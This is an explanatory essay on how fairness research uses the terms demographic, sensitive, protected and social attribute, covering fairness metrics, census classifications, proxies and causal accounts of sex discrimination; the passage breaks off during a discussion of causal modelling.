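# Demographic, Sensitive, Protected and Social Attributes in Fairness Research

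## Why one variable in fairness research has four names

Fairness research studies whether decision systems treat groups of people differently, and when such differences are wrong. Much of it concerns software that learns from past records to help decide which applicants an employer should interview or which borrowers a bank should trust. Researchers usually compare outcomes between groups, such as women and men, so they need a term for the characteristic that separates the groups. They use four: "demographic attribute", from the study of populations; "sensitive attribute", from the handling of private data; "protected attribute", from discrimination law; and "social attribute", from theories about how societies sort people into categories. In many papers, all four refer to the same column in a table of data. The terms are easy to use interchangeably because the mathematics is the same whatever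 the column records.

### What a group fairness test computes

An *attribute* is a characteristic that divides people, such as sex or religion. A *group* is the people who share one value of an attribute, such as women or Muslims. A group fairness test compares how often the groups defined by an attribute get the good outcome of a decision.

Suppose an employer receives applications from 100 women and 100 men, and shortlists 30 of the women and 45 of the men. The difference between the two rates is 15 percentage points. Their ratio is 30/45, or about 0.67, so the employer shortlists women at two-thirds the rate of men.

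Both calculations have a history in the field. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, used the difference. In their own small example four of five men and two of five women get through a selection procedure, a gap of 40 points. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, used the ratio, because the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has long advocated an 80 percent rule of thumb. With X as the attribute (0 for the minority group, 1 for the majority) and C as the decision, their condition for a disparity is

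Pr(C = YES | X = 0) / Pr(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

The shortlist's ratio of 0.67 is below the threshold. Whether we use a ratio or a difference matters when rates are low. Acceptance rates of 1 and 2 percent differ by only one percentage point, but their ratio is 0.5. A system with equal acceptance rates in every group satisfies *demographic parity*.

Some tests need a further piece of information, namely who deserved the good outcome. Say that 40 of the women and 60 of the men were qualified, and that the employer shortlisted nobody else. Then 30 of 40 qualified women got through, and 45 of 60 qualified men, which is 75 percent in each case. The shortlist fails demographic parity and passes the test that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, called equal opportunity:

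Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Here Ŷ is the decision, Y is whether the person was actually qualified, and A is the attribute. They objected to demographic parity partly because a firm could satisfy it by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages matched.

If the column headings were changed so that the 100 women became 100 left-handed applicants and the 100 men became 100 right-handed ones, the gap would still be 15 points, the ratio would still be 0.67, and the rate among the qualified would still be 75 percent in both groups. Hardt and colleagues call tests of this sort "oblivious", meaning that the result depends only on the joint statistics of decision, true outcome and attribute. When each of those takes two values, eight numbers determine the result. Their main concern was that such a test leaves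 out the other features in the data and the workings of the model, but it also leaves out the meaning of A.

Fairness definitions and methods can also be applied to groups that are fictional or that face no discrimination. Google's online glossary of fairness terms explains demographic parity with Lilliputians and Brobdingnagians, the tiny and giant peoples of *Gulliver's Travels*, who apply to an imaginary university. Kamiran and Calders proposed their method for a problem that involves no discrimination. Several interviewers survey hospital patients and must answer vague questions, such as whether a patient is anxious. One of them, working around Eindhoven, sees anxiety more readily than the others. Treating the source of each survey as the "sensitive attribute" keeps a model from predicting unusually high anxiety among people in Eindhoven.

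The formula for the 15-point gap includes none of the facts needed to judge whether the gap is unlawful, or whether the attribute is private or socially important. Legality depends on whether a statute covers hiring and names the attribute, and on what justification the employer can offer. Privacy depends on what could happen to people if others learned the attribute. Social importance depends on how people classify and treat women, or left-handers, outside this one firm.

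### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and proxies

Two of the field's basic concepts come from law, and the shortlist could be an example of either. If the employer marked applicants down for being women, that is *direct discrimination*, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic on which a named law forbids discrimination in stated settings. If the employer instead asked everyone for ten years of unbroken employment, and fewer of the women had it, that could be *indirect discrimination*, which means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The nearest US terms are disparate treatment for direct discrimination and disparate impact for indirect discrimination.

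The American doctrine of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a power company that required high school diplomas and intelligence test scores, both strongly correlated with race. Feldman and colleagues point out that disparate impact is not illegal in itself, since an employer can plead business necessity. A ratio under 0.8 can therefore support a legal claim, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law.

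Either version of events could produce exactly 30 and 45. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that situations with different causes, which people might well judge differently, can have the same joint statistics, in which case no oblivious test can distinguish them.

Computer scientists often simplify the legal concepts of disparate treatment and disparate impact. In Google's glossary, disparate treatment means that the attribute is an input to the algorithm, and disparate impact means that outcomes differ between groups whether or not it is an input. In *The Fairness Field Guide*, a survey that discusses fairness formulas alongside philosophy, sociology and law, Carey and Wu (2022) report Xiang and Raji's objection that disparate treatment in law depends on intent, a human trait, so leaving a variable out of a program is a poor translation of the legal idea.

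Leaving the variable out may also achieve little, because of *proxies*. A proxy is a characteristic, such as a postcode, that correlates with another attribute and can stand in for it. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, illustrates this with invented lending records from New York. Across the city, 25 percent of people are in the "bad" credit class, but in one neighbourhood the figure is 95 percent. The records do not include race, but census data show that 80 percent of the neighbourhood's residents are Black. Of every 100 residents, then, 80 are Black and only 5 are outside the bad class. Even if all 5 are Black, the other 75 Black residents, or about 94 percent, are in it. The lender's rule uses only an address, yet it puts Black residents of that neighbourhood in the bad class at no less than 3.7 times the citywide rate.

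An attribute such as ethnicity can also serve as a proxy for something that can't be observed. Kamiran and Calders imagine a bank that wants to know whether a borrower's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss. The bank cannot observe this, so it uses ethnicity instead. They grant that this might improve the model's predictions, but call the practice ethically and legally unacceptable.

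### What the papers call it

The earliest papers on the subject came from data mining, the automated search for patterns in large datasets, and had no standard term. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) used "discriminatory attributes" and referred to people's membership of "a category or a minority". In the longer version, Ruggieri and colleagues used "protected-by-law groups" and "potentially discriminatory itemsets". They chose itemsets, which are combinations of attribute values, over single attributes because discrimination may affect people with a particular combination, such as pregnant women or older people with little money. The analyst decides which itemsets to list as potentially discriminatory. Their examples of values that might be listed include a low-level job, which is outside what most discrimination statutes cover.

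"Sensitive attribute" was in use by 2010, when Calders and Verwer's *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* looked for classifiers whose results would be independent of a sensitive attribute. Kamiran and Calders kept the term and used it alongside "deprived community". They motivated their work with Australian, American and European discrimination law, not privacy. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), which argued that similar individuals should receive similar treatment, used "protected and non-protected groups". Feldman and colleagues wrote "protected attribute", in keeping with the US doctrine they were trying to formalise. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues used "sensitive attribute" in the first sentence of their abstract and "protected attribute" a few lines later for the same variable.

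The mixture has lasted. *Reranking individuals* (2024) defines a protected group as the demographic group at risk of unfair treatment because of its sensitive attribute, which puts three of the four words into one sentence. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) declares that fairness requires a definition of protected attributes, and then gives examples of sensitive ones. Where authors do define their term, the definitions differ:

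- *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper behind IBM's widely known software toolkit, defines a protected attribute as one that "partitions a population into groups that have parity in terms of benefit received". Presumably it means groups that ought to have parity. Law does not come into it, and the choice depends on the application.
- *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) reserves "protected" for socially salient attributes that human rights law or domain-specific legislation explicitly mentions as prohibited drivers of discrimination.
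- *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (2023) separates the two common words, with "sensitive" for what reveals private information and "protected" for what can serve as a basis for discrimination.

Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, use "sensitive attribute", "protected feature" and "social category" as synonyms. All three refer to an intrinsic attribute of a person that "law, ethics, or social norms" recognise as calling for protection from discrimination or bias. The "or" makes this definition broad, since an attribute can qualify on ethical grounds alone, without legal protection. "Intrinsic" fits less well with "protected feature" and "social category". Discrimination laws commonly cover religion, which a person can adopt or leave, and a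 social category in the sociologist's sense gets much of its meaning from how other people classify the person. This imprecision has a limited effect on the paper, because its main argument is that the field should look beyond such attributes to conditions like school funding and pollution.

Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2020), in *Awareness in Practice*, use "sensitive" more narrowly. They use "sensitive attribute data" to mean details of people's membership of the protected classes in US civil rights law. This suits their subject, which is when American lenders, employers and healthcare companies collect such data to detect discrimination. The term therefore excludes a person's salary or browsing history, even if that person wants to keep it private. They acknowledge that the legal categories are rigid and do not accommodate nonbinary people or membership of several groups at once.

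Carey and Wu reject both usual terms and write "marginalization attribute" instead. Following the scholar Hampton, they argue that calling Black people, LGBTQIA+ people or women "protected groups" is a well-meant but empty gesture, because these groups are in fact oppressed and disparaged and the label does nothing to change that. They also hold that language shapes thought, so mild terms make an unfair system look accidental.

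This is a fair complaint about "protected" as a description of how people live. It is a weaker objection to the legal use, where the word means that a prohibition exists, whether or not anyone obeys it. The new name covers the same list of characteristics, which Carey and Wu still define as those "commonly referenced and reflected in non-discrimination law". They present the passage more as a critique of language than as a request to overhaul the field's terms. But the new name does add a claim about history. The table shows that left-handed applicants had the lower shortlisting rate, but showing that left-handers are marginalised would take evidence from outside it.

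### Wang's distinction among the four terms

In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, the computer scientist Angelina Wang (2025) tries to distinguish the four terms as a small part of a broader argument. She argues that machine learning researchers too readily apply a method built for one attribute, or "axis" in her terms, to another, and so measure racism, sexism and ageism in the same way. She asks researchers to give an explicit reason when they reuse a method for another attribute, but she does not want a separate method for each, since a comparison of wages, for instance, may work well for many groups. She distinguishes the four terms as follows.

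| Term | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic attribute | Demography; also common in marketing | Race and gender, but also hobbies, interests and number of children |
| Protected attribute | Law | Varies with the country and the domain, such as housing or hiring |
| Sensitive attribute | Private data | Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, genetic, biometric, racial and religious data, ideological convictions and trade union membership |
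| Social attribute | The idea that societies construct some categories | Gender or race, but not always age |

An accompanying diagram shows where the terms overlap and differ. Any of the four could describe race, while genetic information, in her example, is sensitive and protected but neither demographic nor social.

Wang thinks loose usage is sometimes acceptable. When researchers work at a level of abstraction where any group could replace any other, she writes, "precision is not needed". The shortlist is an example, since the subtraction is correct whether the heading reads "protected" or "demographic". Precision matters when the work concerns law or privacy. A researcher motivated by US discrimination law needs "protected", because many demographic attributes have no legal protection. One who worries about the risks of collecting data may need "sensitive".

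That exception covers more of the field than it might seem to. Kamiran and Calders' method is general enough to apply to hospital interviewers, yet they justified it by saying that discrimination laws make it illegal to use ordinary classifiers on biased records. Hardt and colleagues likewise begin with machine learning's spread into areas that discrimination law covers. Because such papers give legal reasons for abstract mathematics, a reader could easily take the variable A to be whatever the law protects.

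Wang's account is about a page long and doesn't define the boundaries between the terms, as she acknowledges in the caption to her diagram. She hedges two of the four entries, writing that sensitive attributes "can refer" to private data and that social attributes "tend to refer" to constructed ones. She gives no test for classifying a new attribute. Handedness, for example, looks demographic because it is a characteristic of a population, but so is almost anything one can count about people. The demographic entry already includes hobbies, so it is unclear what it would exclude.

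## Demographic attributes and the description of populations

A *demographic attribute* is a characteristic that people use to describe the make-up of a population. Demographers and census offices use "demographic" more narrowly than a definition that includes hobbies, which would presumably also include handedness and almost anything else about a person. *The Character of the Field of Demography* defines demography as the statistical study of human populations, meaning their size, composition and geographical distribution, and how these change. IUSSP, the international union of demographers, describes composition as the frequency of the recorded values of each characteristic under study. For example, a village's composition by sex might be 110 women and 90 men, and the village also has a composition by age and by language.

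Age and sex also help to predict how a population will change, because a person's chance of having a child, dying or moving depends heavily on them. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Selected Social Characteristics in the United States* estimates for 2020–2024, 83 of every 1,000 women aged 20 to 34 had given birth in the previous twelve months, compared with 34 of every 1,000 aged 35 to 50. Two towns with the same number of women can therefore have quite different numbers of births if the women's ages differ.

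### What census offices call demographic

The international standard for census offices is the United Nations' *Principles and Recommendations for Population and Housing Censuses* (2025). Under this standard, a census records each person's characteristics separately so that statisticians can combine them to count, for example, the widowed women over 70 in one district. The UN sorts its recommended topics under ten headings, including "Demographic and social characteristics". It does not say which of these characteristics are demographic and which are social, but it calls sex and age the most basic demographic variables and advises census offices to estimate either one when it is missing.

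The US Census Bureau treats "social" and "demographic" characteristics as separate categories. Its American Community Survey (ACS), which samples about 3.5 million addresses a year, has a set of profile tables for each, as well as sets for economic and housing characteristics.

| Characteristic | Heading in the United Nations list | Heading in the U.S. Census Bureau profiles, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
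| Sex, age | Demographic and social | Demographic |
| Race, ethnicity | Demographic and social (optional) | Demographic |
| Marital status | Demographic and social | Social |
| Language | Demographic and social (optional) | Social |
| Disability | Demographic and social | Social |
| Religion | Demographic and social (optional) | None |
| Births | Fertility and mortality | Social |
| Education | Educational | Social |
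| Citizenship | International migration | Social |
| Occupation, income | Economic | Economic |

Only sex, age and race or ethnicity come under a "demographic" heading in both columns, and the UN treats ethnicity as optional. The Bureau's own documents also sometimes differ from one another. Its profiles put a person's relationship to the householder under "social" and the number of citizens of voting age under "demographic". A 2023 flyer, the U.S. Census Bureau's *American Community Survey (ACS)*, reverses these. The flyer lists food stamps as an economic topic, whereas an archived list, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Subjects included in the American Community Survey*, puts them under housing.

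German origin now appears in both the "social" profile, where about 41.8 million people have German ancestry, and the race section of the "demographic" profile, where about 17.2 million people are German. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Overlapping Race and Ancestry Estimates in the American Community Survey Data Products* (2025) traces the overlap to a 2020 redesign of the race question, which gave people who ticked "White" or "Black or African American" a space to write in more detail. Before the 2024 tables, detailed figures for groups such as Irish or Haitian came only from the ancestry question. Part of the gap between the two German figures comes from the counting rules. The ancestry table counts a person under both a first and a second ancestry. In the race table, the detailed White groups add up to the total for people who are White and no other race, so nobody can be in two of them.

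These headings help people find a table and have little theory behind them. The phrase "demographic attributes, as defined by the Census Bureau" is less informative than it seems, and a researcher who uses it would do better to list the attributes.

### The marketing sense and some hard cases

Marketers use "demographic" for a much longer list of attributes, including the hobbies, interests and number of children that Wang mentions. EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, notes that "demographics" commonly means the factors themselves rather than the study of populations. Its examples include education, income and household size.

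Marketers and census offices use "demographic" in related senses, since both describe the composition of a population. A shop might find that 30 percent of its customers cycle, and a census office might find that 22 percent of residents are under 18. But the shop chose cycling because it sells things to cyclists. A fairness test that compared cyclists with everyone else would be "demographic" in the marketer's sense, though few readers of a fairness paper would expect such a comparison.

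*Number of children* is on Wang's marketing list, but childbearing is also one of the main subjects of demography. The UN makes "children ever born alive" a core census topic. The ACS asks a narrower question, whether a woman aged 15 to 50 has given birth in the past year, so its fertility items have no values for men. Marketers ask about children to learn who lives in the household, while demographers ask in order to measure birth rates. The subject of a question therefore doesn't by itself show which sense of "demographic" is meant.

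The UN gives *education* its own heading, and the ACS classes it as social. But the University of Vienna's *Demography*, an outline of the discipline, includes educational attainment and labour force participation among the "essential demographic characteristics". All three organisations measure much the same thing and differ only in how they categorise it, so no fact about education could settle the disagreement.

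Whether *income* is an attribute or an outcome depends on the analysis and can't be determined from a census table. In the ACS, median earnings for full-time, year-round workers are $67,361 for men and $55,274 for women, a ratio of 0.82. Here sex is the attribute and income is the outcome. If a hospital compared waiting times for rich and poor patients, income would be the attribute.

The prevalence of *disability*, like the birth rate, varies with age. The Bureau estimates that disability affects 4.9 percent of Americans under 18 and 32.9 percent of those aged 65 or over, excluding the armed forces and people in institutions. That makes it useful for describing a population. An attribute can be demographic even though someone has to choose where to draw the line between its groups, as census offices do with disability. The UN advises them not to ask people directly whether they have a disability.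 It prefers questions about difficulty with walking, seeing, hearing and cognition, and with self-care and communication if there is space. The office must then decide how much difficulty counts as a disability.

The ACS has no question on *religion*. The UN leaves each country to decide whether to include one, and says the country should weigh the demand for the data against the sensitivity of the question. Other surveys can describe the American population by religion, so an attribute can be demographic even if it is not on a country's census form. However, an American employer that wanted to compare the religions of its applicants with those of local residents would find no ACS figures to use.

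A *rare disease* is a less typical demographic attribute. Small numbers alone don't rule it out. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would have about 3,300 cases in the United States, while the ACS demographic profile has a row for the Nome Eskimo Community, with an estimated 1,606 people. The UN's advice on choosing census topics gives better reasons to exclude it. It recommends avoiding questions that are likely to arouse fear or prejudice, avoiding those that interest only a few users, and giving low priority to topics that other records already cover. A question about a rare disease could fail on all three counts. These are reasons to leave it off a census form, but a specialist hospital might still describe its patients by diagnosis.

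Sex and age are the core demographic attributes in the statistical sense. Which other attributes count depends on which population someone is describing and why. For example, handedness is on none of these lists, but an education ministry might well add it if it had to order left-handed scissors.

### How a category becomes a variable

A fairness test requires a demographic value for each person, and there are four common ways to get one. Ana Keller, an invented job applicant, has a Filipino mother and a Black father.

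- **Self-report.** On a form that allows several answers, Keller ticks "Asian" and "Black". The statistical office codes her as two or more races.
- **An observer's judgement.** An interviewer who meets her for a few minutes writes down "Black".
- **Official records.** Her old school file says "Asian", because her mother completed a form that had room for one answer.
- **Inference.** A program estimates her race from her surname and address. If most Kellers in its reference data are white, and so are most of her neighbours, the likeliest category is "White".

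Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) compare self-report, observation and inference in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, a study of the risks of collecting demographic data. Self-report probably gives the most accurate labels, but many people decline to answer. Observers can label everyone in a dataset, but they make more mistakes and cannot judge some attributes, such as sexuality from a photograph of a face. Inference is cheap and works at scale, so companies use it widely, although on its own it carries the greatest risk of error. A fourth method is to use official records, but the United Nations warns that the agencies that keep them may use different definitions and be slow to update them. For ethnicity, it recommends self-declaration with the option of several answers, and says ethnicity should not be derived from citizenship or country of birth.

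Self-report is not always the right choice for a fairness test, however, because the right method depends on how the researcher thinks the discrimination works. Andrus and Villeneuve draw on the sociologist Roth, who distinguishes the race a person identifies with, the race others observe, and the race the person believes others see. Suppose the interviewer turned Keller down because he took her for Black. An audit based on her own answer would put her among applicants of two or more races and could miss the discrimination. If the employer had rejected her before anyone met her, the race people inferred from her name might matter more.

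Coding errors also change the numbers. In the earlier example an employer shortlisted 30 of 100 women and 45 of 100 men. Suppose a program guesses sex from first names and gets 10 people in each group wrong, without regard to who was shortlisted. The column headed "women" now holds 90 women and 10 men, and its expected shortlisting rate is

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 45% = 31.5%

The rate for "men" falls to 43.5 percent by the same reasoning, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 12. With groups of equal size and an error rate *e* in each, the measured gap is (1 − 2*e*) times the true one. Random errors therefore make an employer look fairer than it is. Non-random errors can make the measured gap either too small or too large. For example, a program that infers race from addresses will tend to misclassify people who live among neighbours of another race, and those people may also differ from others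 of their race in income or schooling.

A census office can change a person's group by revising its categories, without learning anything new about the person. US censuses used the category "Mulatto" from 1850 until 1920. In 1997, as Wang recounts, the United States split "Asian Pacific Islander" into "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander". Samoans, for example, moved into the second category. Federal race and ethnicity standards were revised again in 2024, and the U.S. Census Bureau has been working out how and when to apply them.

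Separating Asians from Pacific Islanders matters for fairness tests because the two groups are very unequal in size. In the 2020–2024 estimates, Pacific Islanders would make up only about 3 percent of the old combined category, counting people of one race. If applicants came in those proportions and an employer shortlisted 45 percent of the Asian applicants and 20 percent of the Pacific Islanders, the combined rate would be about 44 percent, which would barely reflect the lower rate for Pacific Islanders. Andrus and Villeneuve similarly criticize a common method for inferring race from names and zip codes because it still puts Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders together.

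### The objection that demographic variables leave too much out

Andrus and Villeneuve's main objection, which better coding would not meet, is that a demographic category is an attempt to "collapse complex social concepts into categorical variables". In their example, being Black in the United States involves not only skin colour but also a history in which society and government oppressed Black people and denied them rights over many generations. A column with the values "Black" and "White" omits that history and presents race as a fixed personal trait, although race depends partly on how people sort and treat one another.

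They think this harms people whom the column describes poorly, such as a nonbinary person given only two options or someone whose identity has changed since the data were collected. They think it also distorts conclusions. When outcomes differ by race, a researcher who takes the variable at face value may attribute the difference to race itself, as medical researchers have often done, and overlook how institutions treated the people concerned. Andrus and Villeneuve describe this as the risk of studying race instead of racism.

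Nobody can show a disparity between groups without first sorting people into groups. Andrus and Villeneuve give an example. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local authorities often left it out. The particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latinx people stayed largely hidden until the data improved, so even crude categories would have been far more useful than missing entries.

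The disagreement is smaller than it first looks. Andrus and Villeneuve want researchers to choose categories with the people concerned, let those people correct their entries, and make more use of interviews and small-scale studies. They do not want to abolish demographic data. Interviews can reveal that a form has no box for someone, or why a group distrusts a service, but they cannot establish that an employer shortlists women at two-thirds the rate of men. Official statisticians already accept much of the criticism. The United Nations calls ethnicity "more a process than a static concept" and expects its categories to change between censuses, but it still recommends that countries which need the data collect them. The objection is strongest when researchers treat a difference between two groups as an explanation of that difference, and much weaker when they only count the people in each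 group.

Researchers cannot tell how carefully to protect an attribute from the fact that it is called "demographic". The UN puts age and religion under the same heading but asks for special care in protecting data on religion. Federal law requires the Census Bureau to keep every answer to the American Community Survey (ACS) confidential, including answers to housing questions such as the number of bedrooms. The label also doesn't indicate whether discrimination law covers an attribute. A statistician can break down a population by age, marital status or language without knowing whether an employer in that country may lawfully consider any of them.

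## Social attributes and socially constructed categories

A *social attribute* is a characteristic whose categories and importance depend on how people classify and treat one another, but writers use the term for three things: a category that social practices create or sustain, such as caste; membership of a group that affects how people deal with one another in many areas of life; and a person's circumstances, such as their school or neighbourhood. The third sense is close to the Census Bureau's use of "social characteristics".

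An attribute can be social in one of these senses but not the others. Chess grandmasters exist only because a federation awards the title, but few people outside chess treat them differently. School funding affects people's lives a great deal, but it is not a category of person.

### Categories that social practice creates

A category is *socially constructed* if it exists, or has its particular boundaries, because of how people classify and treat one another. Such a category is still real. Money, for example, has value only because people accept it, but someone without money still can't pay the rent.

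Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) make the same point about race in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that historical events, political power and colonial conquest shaped racial categories, which could have turned out quite differently and have had serious material effects. One of their examples is US citizenship law, which from 1790 allowed only a "free white person" to naturalise and kept explicitly racial rules until 1952. An applicant's citizenship could therefore depend on a ruling about whether they were white, which their body could not settle. Lawyers arguing these cases could use Iranians as an example both for and against a claim to whiteness.

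For similar reasons, they reject Benthall and Haynes's proposal to replace racial categories with "race-like" ones that a program would derive from patterns of segregation. People would keep sorting one another by race, and would probably see the new categories as races.

Philosophers disagree about how much of race is social. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two views. On a *thin* view, belonging to a race consists of having a few features that social norms pick out, such as appearance and ancestry. On a *thick* view, it also consists of standing in certain relations to other people, such as being subordinate to them. If the thick view is right, ending that subordination would also change what race is.

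*Caste* is a clear case of a constructed category. People usually inherit their caste from their parents, but nothing about newborn babies would distinguish one caste from another without the customs that keep castes apart. Caste also shows that people cannot always leave a constructed category.

Writers who separate *sex* from *gender* use "sex" for bodily features such as chromosomes and hormones, and "gender" for the meanings and practices that people attach to those features. Gender is therefore constructed by definition, while the bodily features are not. But a dataset column labelled "sex" doesn't show which of them an employer responded to. An employer who assumes that women will not want to travel for work, for example, is acting on a belief about how women live rather than on their bodily features.

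*Disability* has a bodily side and a social side. A woman who cannot walk has an impairment whatever anyone thinks of it, but it keeps her out of an office only if the entrance has no ramp. Wang quotes the scholar Hahn, who wrote that people with disabilities had still not refuted the assumption that their lower status comes from biology.

Wang singles out age as the attribute that is not always social, which makes sense if we separate years from age groups. A person's age in years does not depend on how others classify her, but whether she is a "child" or a "pensioner" does, because these groups come with rules and expectations that vary between societies. Mossé and colleagues discuss a girl called Oona who is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". This explanation depends on norms about children as well as on her age in years. In a dataset, age in years is an ordinary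 quantity, but becomes a social category when a researcher divides it at 18 or 65.

### Groups that matter across social life

Social construction alone can't explain which groups fairness researchers choose, because chess grandmasters are also a socially constructed category and nobody runs fairness tests on them. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen uses the idea of a *socially salient group*, in which perceived membership must be "important to the structure of social interactions across a wide range of social contexts" (quoted in Holroyd, 2017, *The social psychology of discrimination*).

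On one account of direct discrimination against groups, the discriminator must treat someone worse because that person belongs, or is thought to belong, to a salient group. The treatment must also either be part of a pattern that does or would leave the group worse off, or come from hostility or a belief that the group's members are inferior.

*Eye colour* is easy to perceive, but in most societies it has little influence on whom people hire, marry or live beside, so it fails the test. However, Hanna and colleagues list it among the physical features that people associate with race. An employer that favoured blue eyes might therefore favour a racial group in practice.

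*Left-handers* are also not a salient group in most places. Scissors and desks often suit right-handers better, but that affects how people deal with objects, not with one another. Some schools used to make left-handed children write with their right hands, so perceived handedness did matter there, but it would have to matter in many other settings as well for left-handers to be a salient group.

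*Caste* clearly meets the definition of a social attribute in India, where it can affect marriage, work and housing. If a family moved to a town where nobody recognised castes, its caste would not be salient. The definition therefore has to be applied to a particular society at a particular time.

People favour their own group even when the grouping is trivial. Holroyd describes experiments in which psychologists grouped participants by whether they tended to overestimate or underestimate the number of dots in a display. Participants typically gave more of the rewards to members of their own group. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition does not count this as group discrimination, because dot estimation does not matter outside the experiment. Holroyd suggests that philosophers who want to include such cases could define salience relative to a context, so that a group might be salient only in a laboratory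 or a single firm. But almost any group that someone singles out could then be salient somewhere, and salience would no longer explain why researchers test for caste before handedness.

The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson thinks that discrimination does not require a salient group, only that the discriminator respond to some perceived difference. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry discusses his example of an employer who hires by hair colour in a society where hair colour has no wider importance. Eidelson holds that discrimination is wrong when it fails to show people the respect they are due as persons, and the employer could fail to show that respect to applicants with the wrong hair colour.

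The entry replies that this covers too much. Most murderers also perceive some difference between their victims and other people, but we call a murder discriminatory only when it is a hate crime. On this view, the concept is useful because it picks out injustices based on salient categories, which have been among the most widespread and serious in history. The hair-colour case is peripheral to that purpose. *Discrimination*, the entry by Sangiuliano that replaced it, describes two more cases that are awkward for anyone who would count every trait. Nepotism disadvantages everyone unrelated to the boss, and an employer who chooses by coin toss disadvantages whoever loses, but neither seems to be discrimination.

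I find the reply persuasive about what fairness researchers should look for first, but it does not show that the hair-colour employer did nothing wrong. A red-haired applicant can try another firm, while a member of a salient group may well face the same treatment there, and again from a landlord or a bank.

Software could weaken this contrast. Suppose most employers in a city bought the same screening program, and it marked down CVs laid out in two columns. Applicants who used that layout would be at a disadvantage nearly everywhere, but Lippert-Rasmussen's definition would leave them out because nobody perceived them as a group.

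Researchers who test language models often use a looser definition. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines a social group as people who share an identity trait, which can be "fixed, contextual, or socially constructed". These options overlap, since caste is socially constructed and also fixed for most people. The group need not matter in many settings, so left-handers would qualify if handedness counts as an identity trait. However, the survey's examples are groups that US discrimination law protects, and it calls the shared trait a "protected attribute".

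The survey's definition of *social bias* introduces something closer to salience, since it covers unequal treatment or outcomes that arise from "historical and structural power asymmetries". A chatbot that insulted left-handers would be treating a social group badly, but this might not be social bias.

### Whether sex has effects of its own

If social practices partly make up a category, it is hard to say what the category itself causes. This matters because many fairness researchers use causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that these diagrams misrepresent sex and race.

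Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to departments with fewer places per applicant. The following invented figures show how this can happen.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
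|---|---|---|
| Maths | 90 of 150 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| History | 10 of 50 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Both | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this method, draws arrows from sex to department choice, from department choice to admission, and directly from sex to admission. The last arrow represents the *direct effect*, which he treats as intentional discrimination. It can be measured by changing sex while holding the department constant. If the applicants are otherwise alike, the direct effect in the table is zero and the whole 20-point gap comes from department choice.

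Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument against this reading has five steps:

1. Causal diagrams rely on *modularity*, which means that one mechanism can, at least in theory, change while the others stay the same.
2. Anyone who draws sex and department choice as separate variables therefore assumes that sex would remain what it is even if it no longer affected what people study.
3. The kind of sex that matters for discrimination is a social status. It consists partly of patterns such as who studies maths, and of what people expect of women and men.
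4. If something partly makes up a status, changing it can change the status too.
5. Department choice is therefore not a separate effect of sex, and the diagram cannot isolate an effect of sex on its own.

They illustrate step 4 with religion. If every Catholic gave up Sunday Mass and attended a Saturday Shabbat service instead, then in a modular diagram, "Catholic" would still keep all its other effects. But Mass helps make Catholicism the religion it is. This claim is about the religion and not each of its members, since one Catholic can stay away from Mass for years and still be a Catholic.

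Step 3 is the most controversial, and they defend it by comparing sex with attached earlobes. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be unfair, but it would have nothing to do with how society treats people with attached earlobes. If sex were only a bodily trait, they argue, rejecting women would be wrong in the same limited way. Since sex discrimination is a distinctive and more serious wrong, the category of sex must include the social arrangements that make it so.

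That conclusion does not quite follow. Someone with a thin view could say that sex consists of bodily features, and that the way society treats women explains why acting on those features does so much harm. The social arrangements would then matter morally without being part of what sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann acknowledge that they do not defend constructionism systematically, and they do not explore how to decide which features make up a category.

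If their argument is right, the percentages in the table are still correct, but the zero doesn't measure the effect of sex alone or settle whether the university discriminated. If equal numbers of women and men applied to study maths, maths might no longer be "a male-y thing", as they put it. How admissions staff would treat women in that world may tell us little about discrimination in this one. They want researchers to first draw a *constitutive diagram* showing what makes up the category, and then debate which ways of acting on it are wrong.

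### The reply from causal modelling

Mossé and colleagues accept that race and sex may be socially constructed, but they think both can still be causes. They attribute the trouble to putting a category and its components in the same diagram. They imagine a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can say it pecked because the object was crimson, or because it was red.

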